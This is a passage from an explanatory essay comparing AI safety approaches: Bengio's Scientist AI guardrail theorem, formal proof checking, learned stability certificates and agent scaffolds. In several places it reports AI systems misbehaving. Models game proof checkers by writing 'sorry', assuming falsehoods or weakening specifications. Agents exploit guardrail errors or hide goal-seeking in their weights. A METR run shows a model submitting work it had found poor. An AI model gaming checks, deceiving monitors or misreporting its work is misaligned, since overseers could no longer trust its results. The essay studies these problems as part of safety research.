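Suppose at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, so R_shell is 10^-9. If training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result is at most 10^3 × 10^-9 = 10^-6, or one in a million. If training can multiply it by 100 million, the limit is 10^8 × 10^-9 = 0.1, or one in ten. The rarity of dangerous networks therefore gives little protection if training can greatly increase their share.

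The argument for a small R_shell is that severe harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

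The paper also gives a geometric version of the argument, which treats the Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. If all directions are equally likely and 10,000 of a million questions matter for the harm, those 10,000 account for 1% of the squared error on average. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 2%, the paper's formula limits the share of dangerous Predictors to about 10^-850.

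Both numbers depend on the errors being unrelated, and a network's errors usually aren't. One systematic error, such as underestimating harm that builds up slowly, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had that error, R_shell would be at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues say the first calculation only gives a sense of scale and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also grant that the geometric estimate can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

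Another difficulty is that R_shell covers the low-loss bands, where training is supposed to end. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design protects against anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do, and that such a network could do little evil. This is true of a typical random network, which outputs nonsense. But a random network that happened to fall into a low-loss band would predict the world about as well as a trained one, so its randomness is no longer reassuring. The share can't be measured by sampling either, because random networks almost never land in those bands. The paper acknowledges that experiments could refute the claim that R_shell is small but could not establish it.

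They argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards harm. Any enrichment would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training responds to. They suggest comparing networks with the same loss to see whether features such as gradient size predict which ones are dangerous. But the link might not be accidental. If planning towards goals improves a network's predictions, training for accuracy will favour networks that plan, and some of those plans might concern the network's own answers.

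A network could also hold beliefs that it never expresses, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that his system may withhold what it knows but won't lie. The paper is more cautious. The Explainer has to express its reasons in sentences whose probabilities are consistent with each other, which makes a false explanation harder to sustain. But the paper concedes that a goal-seeking process could be hidden in the weights, give coherent explanations and still distort the answers that matter for safety. It relies on the theorem to make this unlikely, so the argument again depends on the size of R_shell and C_bad.

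Bengio and colleagues list much else that they have not established:

- The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or harm from uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation.
- It measures harm by the posterior, and the data may not contain enough information for the posterior to recognise a hazard.
- It assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and it leaves out users who craft questions to deceive the system.
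- The paper states requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method for doing it.
- The claims about accuracy hold as data and computation grow without limit, and the authors give no error bounds for realistic amounts.
- They have not proved that several Predictors are safe together, or that an agent built on one is safe.

### The answer to the compute objection

Scientist AI has a more direct answer to the bitter lesson than the other three designs. Nearly all of its ability would come from one large network trained on a vast amount of text. Bengio and colleagues expect it to work with the same architectures, raw data and computation as an ordinary language model. It keeps the information a language model learns from, since it could still predict the next word by estimating the probability of each possible continuation. Bengio adds that the design doesn't depend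 on any particular architecture, so it could use whatever other developers discover about memory or continual learning.

More computation should also make the Predictor safer. The data are fixed during a training run, so extra computation brings the Predictor closer to the posterior and improves its estimates of harm along with its other estimates. Defenders of the other designs have to show that safety structure won't slow a system down, whereas Scientist AI's designers hope that a single training objective will produce both accuracy and safety. But extra computation can't make up for missing data about a hazard.

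The knowledge people build into Scientist AI is mostly about evidence, such as the difference between a measurement and a claim, and is very different from the chess features built into Deep Blue. Sutton might still object to the Explainer because it requires the system to reason in sentences, as people believe they do. A network might predict better with internal representations that have no equivalent in words. The design allows for this because the Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, but the more it does so, the less we can learn from its explanations.

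Bengio expects the structured reasoning to help because each step of an explanation has its own probability and has to fit with the others. An ordinary model can write a persuasive chain of thought that doesn't support its conclusion. He also expects a model that learns causes to cope better when the world changes, because causal laws stay the same. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody has trained a large Predictor to test them.

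The claim that Scientist AI needs no more computation is also untested, and the paper calls it an engineering requirement. The Explainer seems likely to require some extra computation. If the network had to evaluate ten proposed explanations for every record, training would take roughly ten times as much computation. If available computation grew fourfold each year, that would put Scientist AI about 1.7 years behind a rival without the extra step.

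### Whether agents learn better

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that an AI limited to informing people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than one that acts. The agent has an economic advantage because it can make a trade at once, while an AI that only recommends trades has to wait for a person to make them. The claim about intelligence counts more strongly against Bengio's proposal. Gwern thinks every problem, including how to learn, is a reinforcement learning problem, so an agent that can act on its own learning will get better at learning.

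Finding a leak shows why this might be true. If one of 1,024 sections of pipe is leaking, an inspector who tests them one at a time in random order needs about 512 tests on average. A second inspector has the same reasoning ability but can also shut off any group of sections and see whether the loss of water stops. The second inspector needs only ten tests, because these experiments are more informative and can halve the possibilities each time.

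Bengio's reply fits this example well. Given good probabilities, ordinary mathematics is enough to work out which experiment would yield the most information, which here is shutting off half the remaining sections. The scaffold could propose that experiment after the guardrail had checked it for harm. The Predictor therefore doesn't need goals to identify a good experiment. But something has to carry the experiment out, and then the system as a whole is acting.

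The Predictor could learn some causes without acting, because it would learn from records of other people's experiments. Anyone who reads the results of a clinical trial, for example, can learn what the drug does. Some critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting, and their objection is stronger where nobody has yet done the right experiment.

Giving up reinforcement learning on outcomes is probably the larger sacrifice, because Mowshowitz credits much of OpenAI's progress after GPT-4 to later training. Rob Wiblin made a similar point when he interviewed Bengio. He recalled that a year or two earlier, models had been extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and that developers fixed this with a lot of extra training.

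Bengio once showed a roomful of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." He told Wiblin that the Predictor could learn practical skills from records of what any agent did and what followed, without being rewarded for the results. Given millions of recorded attempts to book a flight, for example, it could learn which actions tend to lead to a ticket.

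How much this loses depends on the task. In mathematics and programming, checked proofs and program outputs count as facts, so the Predictor can learn from them freely. The paper also allows developers to train a component that chooses which tools to use, provided that success means more accurate predictions. The loss is greater in tasks where nobody has tried the best strategies. AlphaZero, for example, had to play against itself to find such strategies. Training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would violate the theorem's conditions, so another system would have to discover these strategies first.

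### An agent built from the Predictor

By April 2026 Bengio was planning to build an agent from the Predictor as well as a system that doesn't act. He told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained the non-acting system better, and that the world is demanding agents. For each possible action, the agent's scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. It would then choose an action that is likely to succeed and unlikely to cause harm.

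Bengio warns that an agent trained separately, by reinforcement learning, can learn where the guardrail makes mistakes and exploit them. He calls the fully adversarial case hopeless, since no guardrail is perfect. He therefore wants to train one network jointly to judge usefulness and harm, so that the agent never pursues an action where the estimate of harm is unreliable. The network would also give a confidence interval for each estimate, and the system would reject actions whose risk it couldn't judge well.

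Bengio concedes Gwern's point about acting. People will pay for agents, and he now plans to supply them. He has not conceded the point about learning, because the network would still learn about the world by explaining records. The division of labour is plausible and resembles LeCun's design, except that this agent wouldn't need a fixed formula for harm.

The extension answers the objection only if the safety guarantee still holds once it is added, which is doubtful. The theorem relies on the idea that dangerous behaviour is rare and that training can't find it without a signal that it is getting closer. An agent that compares many actions supplies that signal after training. In the earlier example of an AI that compares a million plans, about 100 harmful ones passed as safe. Even if the confidence intervals exposed 99 of them, the agent would choose the remaining one if it looked better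 than the safe plans.

Bengio said in April that the same kind of mathematics would cover the agent, but the July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. Until he publishes that work, the guarantee applies only to a system that answers questions, even though the commercial case increasingly depends on one that acts.

The distinction matters less if people carry out whatever the Predictor recommends. One critic points out that the best answer to a question about curing cancer might be a plan that includes building an agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch this, but it would have to predict what that agent would do.

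### Cost, experiments and the risk of arriving late

Bengio does not expect a Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size, but that is still far more than LawZero can afford. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more, which he hoped would amount to hundreds of millions. He thought hundreds of millions would pay for a proof of concept, and that a full-scale model would take billions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had since donated computing resources, but did not give the amount.

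The first product is meant to be a guardrail for other companies' agents. Wiblin estimated that an equally capable guardrail would roughly double a company's computing costs, because the company would have to train two models, and Bengio agreed. Elsewhere in the interview, Bengio said a guardrail could use less computation because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also criticised today's small monitors, saying a smarter agent could find a way around them. The relocation argument applies here, because a guardrail can use less computation and still provide protection only if predicting harm is much easier than causing it.

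LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch on the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to continue training a larger existing model on the new objective and measure whether it becomes less deceptive without losing ability. Most of the open models its researchers have tried did worse on standard tests after a little further training of any kind, which makes it harder to tell whether the new objective itself reduces ability. Bengio takes the drop as a sign that developers had fitted the models too closely to those tests.

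The only experiment in the papers on LawZero's research page was on ordinary language models. While models with 8 to 32 billion weights read a particular sentence, researchers either switched off some of their internal activity or added random noise to it. The models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. Since developers have switched off activity in this way during training, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This supports Bengio's worry about today's models, but it isn't evidence that his alternative works.

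According to Wiblin, critics worry that frontier systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio has no guarantee that it will arrive in time. He wants a plan that gives some protection whenever it is needed, starting with a rough guardrail and adding stronger assurances if time allows. He said the agent might take "more years than months".

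The quickest way to build a guardrail is to adapt an existing model, but the theorem requires training from scratch. Bengio thinks an adapted guardrail would probably be fine anyway, though it would start from a model that had already learned to imitate people, and imitation is one of the two sources of hidden goals he set out to remove.

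## Learned systems checked by proof

Scientist AI's guardrail works only if a large trained network judges harm correctly. A proof checker needs no such network, however capable the AI whose proofs it checks. Defenders of proof-based designs base their main reply to the bitter lesson on this difference. They grant that telling a system how to solve a problem usually works less well than relying on learning and computation. But they argue that this history doesn't count against checking the system's answers, because people can define what counts as a correct answer and still let the system find one through learning and computation.

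### From the rules of chess to the rules of proof

AlphaZero, which learned to play chess from the rules alone, fits this reply well. The rules of chess fill a few pages but permit about 10^47 positions, and the rules of shogi permit about 10^71, according to *Learning to Play*. Stating the rules was therefore much easier than mastering the game, and the rules never limited the program as its play improved.

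A later DeepMind program, MuZero, is better evidence for the critics. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero plans with a model of the game that it has learned. It turns what it observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into an internal state that need not resemble a board. It predicts how that state would change after each move it considers, and searches through these predictions much as AlphaZero searched through real positions. MuZero stayed superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on Atari games, whose rules nobody had written down for it.

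The exact rules that people had supplied for planning turned out to be unnecessary, and the learned model that replaced them was unreadable. This counts against trying to keep a world model readable by writing it by hand. But MuZero still trained on real games, and the real rules determined who had won. The two programs are much stronger evidence for testing results exactly than for writing a model of the world by hand.

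DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the same approach to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Proof steps replace moves, and Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, replaces the referee. Training taught AlphaProof which steps to try but could not change which were valid. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand.

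Other learned provers also improved quickly, while the standard for a valid proof stayed the same. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal language, rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025. Seed-Prover, which reached that score, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad with the help of a separate geometry program.

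### Why a checker gains from computation

A proof checker can help a learning system improve, rather than slowing it down for the sake of safety. Developers can let a model attempt a proof thousands of times, keep the attempts that pass the checker, and train the model on them.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one valid proof in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. The checker will identify any valid proof among the failures.

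If a trained judge that wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts replaced the checker, roughly 91% of the attempts it accepted would be wrong. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 are valid, and the judge would accept those along with about 999 of the 99,900 bad ones. A model trained on the accepted attempts would mostly learn to produce bad proofs that the judge accepts. More computation would make this worse, because the search would be for the judge's errors as well as for valid proofs.

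Sutton's two general methods, search and learning, both need a score that stays meaningful when a system is heavily optimized to raise it. Proof checkers are one of the few sources of such a score. Researchers now use them for software as well as mathematics. For example, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) tests its methods partly on completing and repairing Lean proofs in an existing code repository.

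A proof checker rejects a nearly finished proof just as it rejects nonsense, so a model that never finds a valid proof has little to learn from. Developers have to start with problems the model can sometimes solve, or give it the checker's error messages.

### HACMS and proof by hand

The clearest evidence that proofs can protect a real machine comes from a program older than today's language models. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA paid researchers to rebuild the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Before the work began, professional hackers spent six weeks trying to break in and found serious flaws in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, crash its operator's computer and take over the controls.

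The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that an attacker could not exploit errors in how the code used memory, and that the code would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The hackers came back for another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not get in.

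The second test comes closer to the problem of a capable but untrusted AI. The researchers added unverified software, a camera program running on Linux, to the same computer as the critical software. They separated the two with seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that had been proved able to keep programs in separate compartments. This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux compartment. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying but could not escape from the compartment or disturb the flight.

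The proof doesn't depend on what is in the compartment, so it would still have held if the camera program had been a neural network. The researchers later added a verified monitor that overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside a set area. This monitor is a simple example of a gatekeeper, and its specification can be written as a boundary on a map.

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took a great deal of work. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct, and nine more improving their tools. At that rate, proving a million lines correct would take 1,100 person-years. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide at under 5,000. Fisher and colleagues therefore advised engineers to verify only the most critical code, and to write it together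 with its proof instead of trying to verify existing code.

On these figures, a critic could fairly have compared proofs to the handmade features of early computer vision, since both depended on a few specialists and computation did little to speed up their work. Passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles in seL4 and 206 in a similar unverified kernel, so the performance penalty was only about 10%.

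### Proofs written by AI

Bursuc and colleagues tested whether language models could take over this work. They use "vericoding" to mean having an AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. One of their tasks is to write a function that adds two numbers written as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the output to be a list of zeros and ones whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. The model must also prove that the function meets this specification for every possible pair of lists.

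The benchmark has 12,504 specifications written in Dafny, Lean or Verus, which works with the programming language Rust. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proof, while in Lean the author usually supplies more of the steps. On most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages between them. None of the models was specially trained for these tasks.

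| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worse in Lean mostly because their training data contained far more Lean mathematics than Lean programs. The models wrote the programs easily but had trouble proving them correct. On an older test, in which a model only has to complete the proof of an existing Dafny program, the best single score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

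Some models in the experiment also tried to get around the checker. In Lean, a model can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and in Verus it can tell the verifier to assume something false, from which anything follows. Another trick is to rewrite the specification so that any program meets it, so a checker is hard to game only if the specification is also protected. The researchers blocked these tricks by scanning the submissions and preventing models from changing the specification.

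These figures are from 2025, and the scale was far larger by October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, and together they are about 375 times as long as the seL4 proof.

The comparison makes Claude's work look somewhat better than it is, because AI-written proofs may be much longer than necessary, and a few security properties are a weaker guarantee than the full correctness that the seL4 team proved. But nobody has to read the proofs, so their length matters little. Claude also worked on existing code, which Fisher and colleagues had advised engineers not to try. And it worked on the compiled form, which is what a computer runs, so users of the libraries don't have to trust that a compiler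 translated them correctly.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) draws an economic conclusion from another large AI-assisted project. It argues that verification was an extra cost for sixty years but becomes necessary for using code that AI writes faster than people can review. This is one project's assessment of its own work, but the reasoning is sound, since a company gains little from a million new lines of code it can't check.

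Some of this work now concerns the computers that run AI. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project to build provably correct software for serving language models to many users at once. Such software often processes different customers' requests on the same chip, and a flaw could expose one customer's data to another. ARIA, the British agency that funds the project, starts from the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Keystone is similar to the wall that seL4 put around the camera program, and neither limits what a model may tell its users.

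*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that AI coding agents will make proofs practical for many components but won't eliminate every risk. The ranking seems reasonable, because formal verification can block most of the ways an AI might break out of its computer, but none that rely on people.

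### A theorem that a stranger could recheck

OpenAI's recent mathematics shows how large the gap between finding a proof and checking it can be. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes on the order of N log N operations for N samples. Since 1965 nobody had known whether the logarithm was necessary. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI settled the question for linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the result. Any such circuit needs at least a constant times

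N × (log N)^(1/2)

operations, and for every ε > 0, however small, there is a circuit that needs no more than about N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε).

OpenAI published a Lean proof with the paper, which answered a question mathematicians had worked on for decades. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on an Apple M1 Max computer and found no unfinished steps or added axioms. The build took about four hours, so anyone with a good personal computer could now confirm the answer. Ikesan also changed the theorem's exponent from 1/2 to 1/3, and the check correctly failed.

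The same release includes a proof about how many operations it takes to multiply matrices, which also affects how hard it is to tell whether a list contains a repeated item. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt that proof and ran it through two checkers, written separately in different programming languages so that a bug in one would be unlikely to appear in the other. The auditors also found that OpenAI's Lean proof covered one type of network but not the ordinary logic circuits that many readers would have in mind, so they wrote a further proof to connect the two.

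The Fourier theorem has similar limits. The Lean proof leaves out one of the paper's corollaries, about multiplying polynomials. More importantly, the theorem covers only the number of operations, while real programs spend much of their running time moving data through memory. Maier points out that the possible gain is small. With a million samples, the logarithm is roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5, so an ideal program would still need about a quarter or a fifth as many operations as today's. The proof that the fast Fourier transform is not optimal gives no reason to expect faster medical scanners.

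*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, quotes the company's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Readers have to judge those results by following the argument or trusting the model. According to the relocation argument, every safeguard will leave people in this position.

### Certificates for learned controllers

Engineers can also prove facts about how a neural network will control a machine, even if nobody understands the network. Say a trained controller adjusts the pumps to keep a reservoir at its target level. Engineers can guarantee that the level always returns to the target by finding a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the distance from the target that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. A Lyapunov function is a kind of certificate, a mathematical object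 that may be hard to find but is easier to check.

Suppose the engineers can show that, for every level the reservoir might reach,

|next x| ≤ 0.9|x|

They choose V = x². Squaring both sides of the inequality gives

next V ≤ 0.81x² = 0.81V

After n steps, V is at most 0.81^n times its starting value, so V and x both shrink towards zero. A level that starts 10 cm too high is less than 1 cm from the target after 22 steps, because 10 × 0.9^22 is about 0.98. This argument doesn't depend on how the controller was trained or whether it learned something strange.

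The difficulty is in proving the first inequality for every x, including levels that never came up in training. For a tiny network, a person can do it by hand. Let the next level be x + u, where u is the controller's output, and let the network have two units:

u = −0.5 × max(x, 0) + 0.4 × max(−x, 0)

When x is positive, the second unit is off and the next level is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. When x is negative, the first unit is off and the next level is x − 0.4x = 0.6x. Either way, |next x| is at most 0.6|x|, which is well within the limit, so checking two cases covers infinitely many levels. But a network with 100 such units can have up to 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of on and off, too many for any computer to check one by one.

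Verification tools therefore work with ranges. For x between 1 and 2, the output of this network lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next level between 0 and 1.5. The limit at x = 1 is 0.9, so this rough calculation can't prove the inequality, even though it is true. If the tool takes a narrower range, from 1 to 1.1, the next level must lie between 0.45 and 0.6, which proves the inequality for that range.

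The number of ranges to check grows very quickly with the number of variables a machine has, such as positions, speeds and angles. If a tool cut each variable into 20 slices, it would have to check 400 combinations for two variables, 160,000 for four and 25.6 billion for eight. Real tools calculate tighter bounds and cut only where needed, which reduces this growth but doesn't eliminate it.

Progress has been slow partly for this reason. According to *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), researchers began using neural networks as certificates in 2005, and for years handled only very small systems. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao first trained a controller and its Lyapunov function together, so that the controller could learn behaviour that is easier to prove stable. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports that earlier methods with full proofs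 handled two to four variables, and that one failed on a six-variable model of an aircraft. Its own method handled eight variables, for controllers that measure only some of them directly. The paper calls this moderate and leaves camera images to future work, where even a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers.

A certificate also depends on the engineers' description of the machine. If leaks and rain can shift the reservoir by up to 0.5 cm per step in ways the description omits, the guarantee weakens to

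|next x| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.5

In the long run the level may then stay as far as 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 cm from the target, which is probably fine for a reservoir. The engineers can calculate how much protection they have lost only because they know a limit on the error, and for many systems nobody knows such a limit.

Computer chips avoid most of this problem because their designers already describe them in a formal language. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses the neural network itself as the certificate. For the requirement that a chip eventually answer every request, a suitable certificate might be the number of requests ahead in the queue. If that number falls at every step while a request waits, it must eventually reach zero, so no request can wait forever.

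For a real chip, nobody may know which quantity to use. Giacobbe and colleagues run the design on random inputs and train a network to assign each state a number that never rises and always falls when a potential violation continues. A solver then searches all possible steps for one where the network breaks this rule. If it finds one, that step can become a new training example. If there is none, the requirement holds for as long as the chip runs. On 194 standard problems with time limits of up to five hours, this method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool and 60% more than one of the two academic tools.

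The researchers built in almost no knowledge of how any particular chip works, which is very close to what Sutton recommends. Their method still produces a proof, but it uses learning in place of decades of specialised engineering.

### Where the specification comes from

Each of these proofs starts with a statement that somebody had to write. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what else a proof about software depends on, including a model, a set of assumptions and a match between the verified program and the one in use. For example, Fisher and colleagues describe how the researcher John Regehr tested compilers with random programs and found bugs even in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. All the bugs were in parts the proof did not cover, and six years of processor time spent testing the verified part turned up no errors.

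The specification can also be wrong, and AI may now write it. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that this is the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. For example, a program asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Lahiri specifies the second meaning with two formal conditions: every number in the output must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the output.

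Even these conditions are too weak. Neither limits how often a number may appear in the output, so 1, 1, 3, 4 satisfies both. A function meant to remove duplicates could therefore be proved to meet the specification and still return them. If a specialist can miss this in a two-line example written to show the value of precision, people will surely miss worse errors in a thousand-line specification.

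Lahiri gives a similar case in which expert reviewers missed the flaw. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats, but it didn't require the result to include the shared elements. The reviewers rated the specification strong, even though an empty result always satisfies it.

Automated tests can catch some of these errors. The tester takes an example with a known answer, makes several wrong versions of that answer, and counts how many of them the specification rejects. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], and wrong versions could be [2, 3, 5], [2, 2, 3], [2] and the empty list. GPT-4's specification rejects the first two and accepts the others, so it scores 50%. Adding the requirement that every shared element must appear in the result raises the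 score to 100%. But the score depends on which wrong answers the tester thinks of, and only the user can settle what the user meant.

Asking users what a program should do helps them judge AI-written code. The tool TiCoder finds inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A more formal system, 3DGen, has turned the written standards for 20 network formats into verified programs for reading them, but those standards were already unusually precise.

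Bursuc and colleagues found the same weakness in their own benchmark when they inspected a sample of successful solutions. The specification was too weak in roughly 9% of them and a poor translation of the original in another 15%, so about a quarter of the proofs were valid but proved something other than what the researchers had intended. These errors were mostly accidental. An AI that had its own aims and wrote both the specification and the program could look for a specification that people would approve but that still let it do harm.

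Weak specifications also damage the training signal. A model trained on accepted proofs will learn that an empty list is a valid answer if the specification allows it. Lahiri describes a system that filtered AI-written specifications and proofs with tests like the one above, then trained on what passed. It proved 3.6 times as many programs correct as GPT-4o, which had no such training. The checker can stay fixed as computation grows, but people will have to keep improving the statements they give it.

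Most software has no formal specification, as Mike Dodds argues in *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay published by Galois, the company that designed the language for much of the HACMS quadcopter's code. The exceptions tend to be properties that mean the same thing in almost every program, such as "never read memory outside the space set aside for this list," which people can define once and reuse in thousands of libraries. Two experts would probably define "never manipulate the user" differently, and a capable AI could satisfy either definition while doing what both experts meant to forbid. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that guaranteed safe AI requires far more than the models structural engineers use for bridges, because it needs a formal statement of safety.

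### Which arguments the evidence answers

This evidence is most damaging to the relocation argument, which assumes that judging an AI's actions takes roughly as much intelligence as coming up with them. That assumption is false for theorems, chips and the memory safety of software, and the gap between solving and checking seems to widen as AI improves. The assumption remains plausible for harms that nobody can state formally. Guarding against manipulation, for example, still takes about as much understanding of people as manipulating them does, and a proof checker can't provide it. The strength of the relocation argument therefore depends on how many catastrophic harms have to pass through something people can specify, such as a computer network, a chip or a valve. HACMS suggests that quite a few do, as long as engineers build the protections before they need them.

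The capability argument is also weaker, but only for tasks whose answers can be checked. On those tasks, learned systems kept improving under a fixed checker, which gave them something reliable to learn from. The hand-proved kernels of the past depended on scarce experts, but language models, which are products of the same general methods that the critics favour, now do much of that work. MuZero is the main reason for caution, because it suggests that developers who insist on a handwritten world model as well as an exact test may lose some capability.

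None of this weakens the competition argument much. Proofs now take far less effort to produce, which should shorten the delay they cause, but a company can still release an unverified system first, and seL4 protects only the machines that run it.

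## Whether structure around a model keeps paying as models improve

If Shah's crossover model is right, designed structure should help less on any given task as models improve, but keep helping with tasks that a model can't yet do alone. Researchers have tested this by running the same model inside simple and elaborate scaffolds, and by comparing single agents with teams. Like Sutton, they mostly count successes, so their results are much more relevant to the capability argument than to safety.

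### Coding agents

The simplest useful scaffold is a loop called ReAct. The model chooses an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. More elaborate scaffolds add planners, reviewers or several attempts in parallel. SWE-bench, which tests AI on real software problems, has a public leaderboard for systems of every kind. To compare the models themselves, its maintainers use mini-SWE-agent, a ReAct loop with a command line and "no special scaffold structure". Using the same scaffold for every model makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how much a better scaffold would add.

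METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) addresses that question. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes about half the time. METR usually measures it with ReAct or with its own scaffold, Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

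METR compared these with two commercial products that AI companies had optimised for their own models. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor and much longer instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start extra agents to search code or plan the next steps.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear advantage over the scaffold it was compared with. METR resampled its results many times to see how often the ranking held. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

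METR had also seen no major gain from the commercial scaffolds in rougher tests going back to April 2025, so the benefit seems to have been small all along, with little room to shrink as models improved. In a preliminary comparison, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so the same structure can apparently help one strong model and hinder another.

Some runs went wrong in ways that the scaffold may have encouraged. In Claude Code, Opus once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of starting again. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering more help, although no user was present. METR points out that people normally use both products interactively and check the work along the way. Its test left out this human oversight, although a person's chance to stop the agent is probably the most valuable part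 of these scaffolds for safety.

### Teams of agents

Teams of agents are closer to the designs that Drexler proposed. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared such teams with single agents on 15 datasets. For three tests, the researchers took the published scores that each team's designers had obtained with earlier OpenAI models, and repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

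| Test | Earlier model, one agent | Earlier model, team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The team's lead fell from 20.7 points to 3.0 on HumanEval, from 16.0 to 1.2 on MBPP and from 8 to 0.8 on GSM8K. Some of this decline was inevitable, because an agent that already scores 90% can't gain 20 points. But the team also eliminated a smaller share of the errors. That share fell from 63% (20.7 of 33.0 points) to 31% (3.0 of 9.8) on HumanEval, from 33% to 6% on MBPP and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K.

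The older scores may exaggerate the decline, since people who design a team have little reason to get the most out of the single agent they compare it with. When Gao and colleagues themselves replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash, the number of problems that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved both hardly changed, so the team's lead must have stayed about the same.

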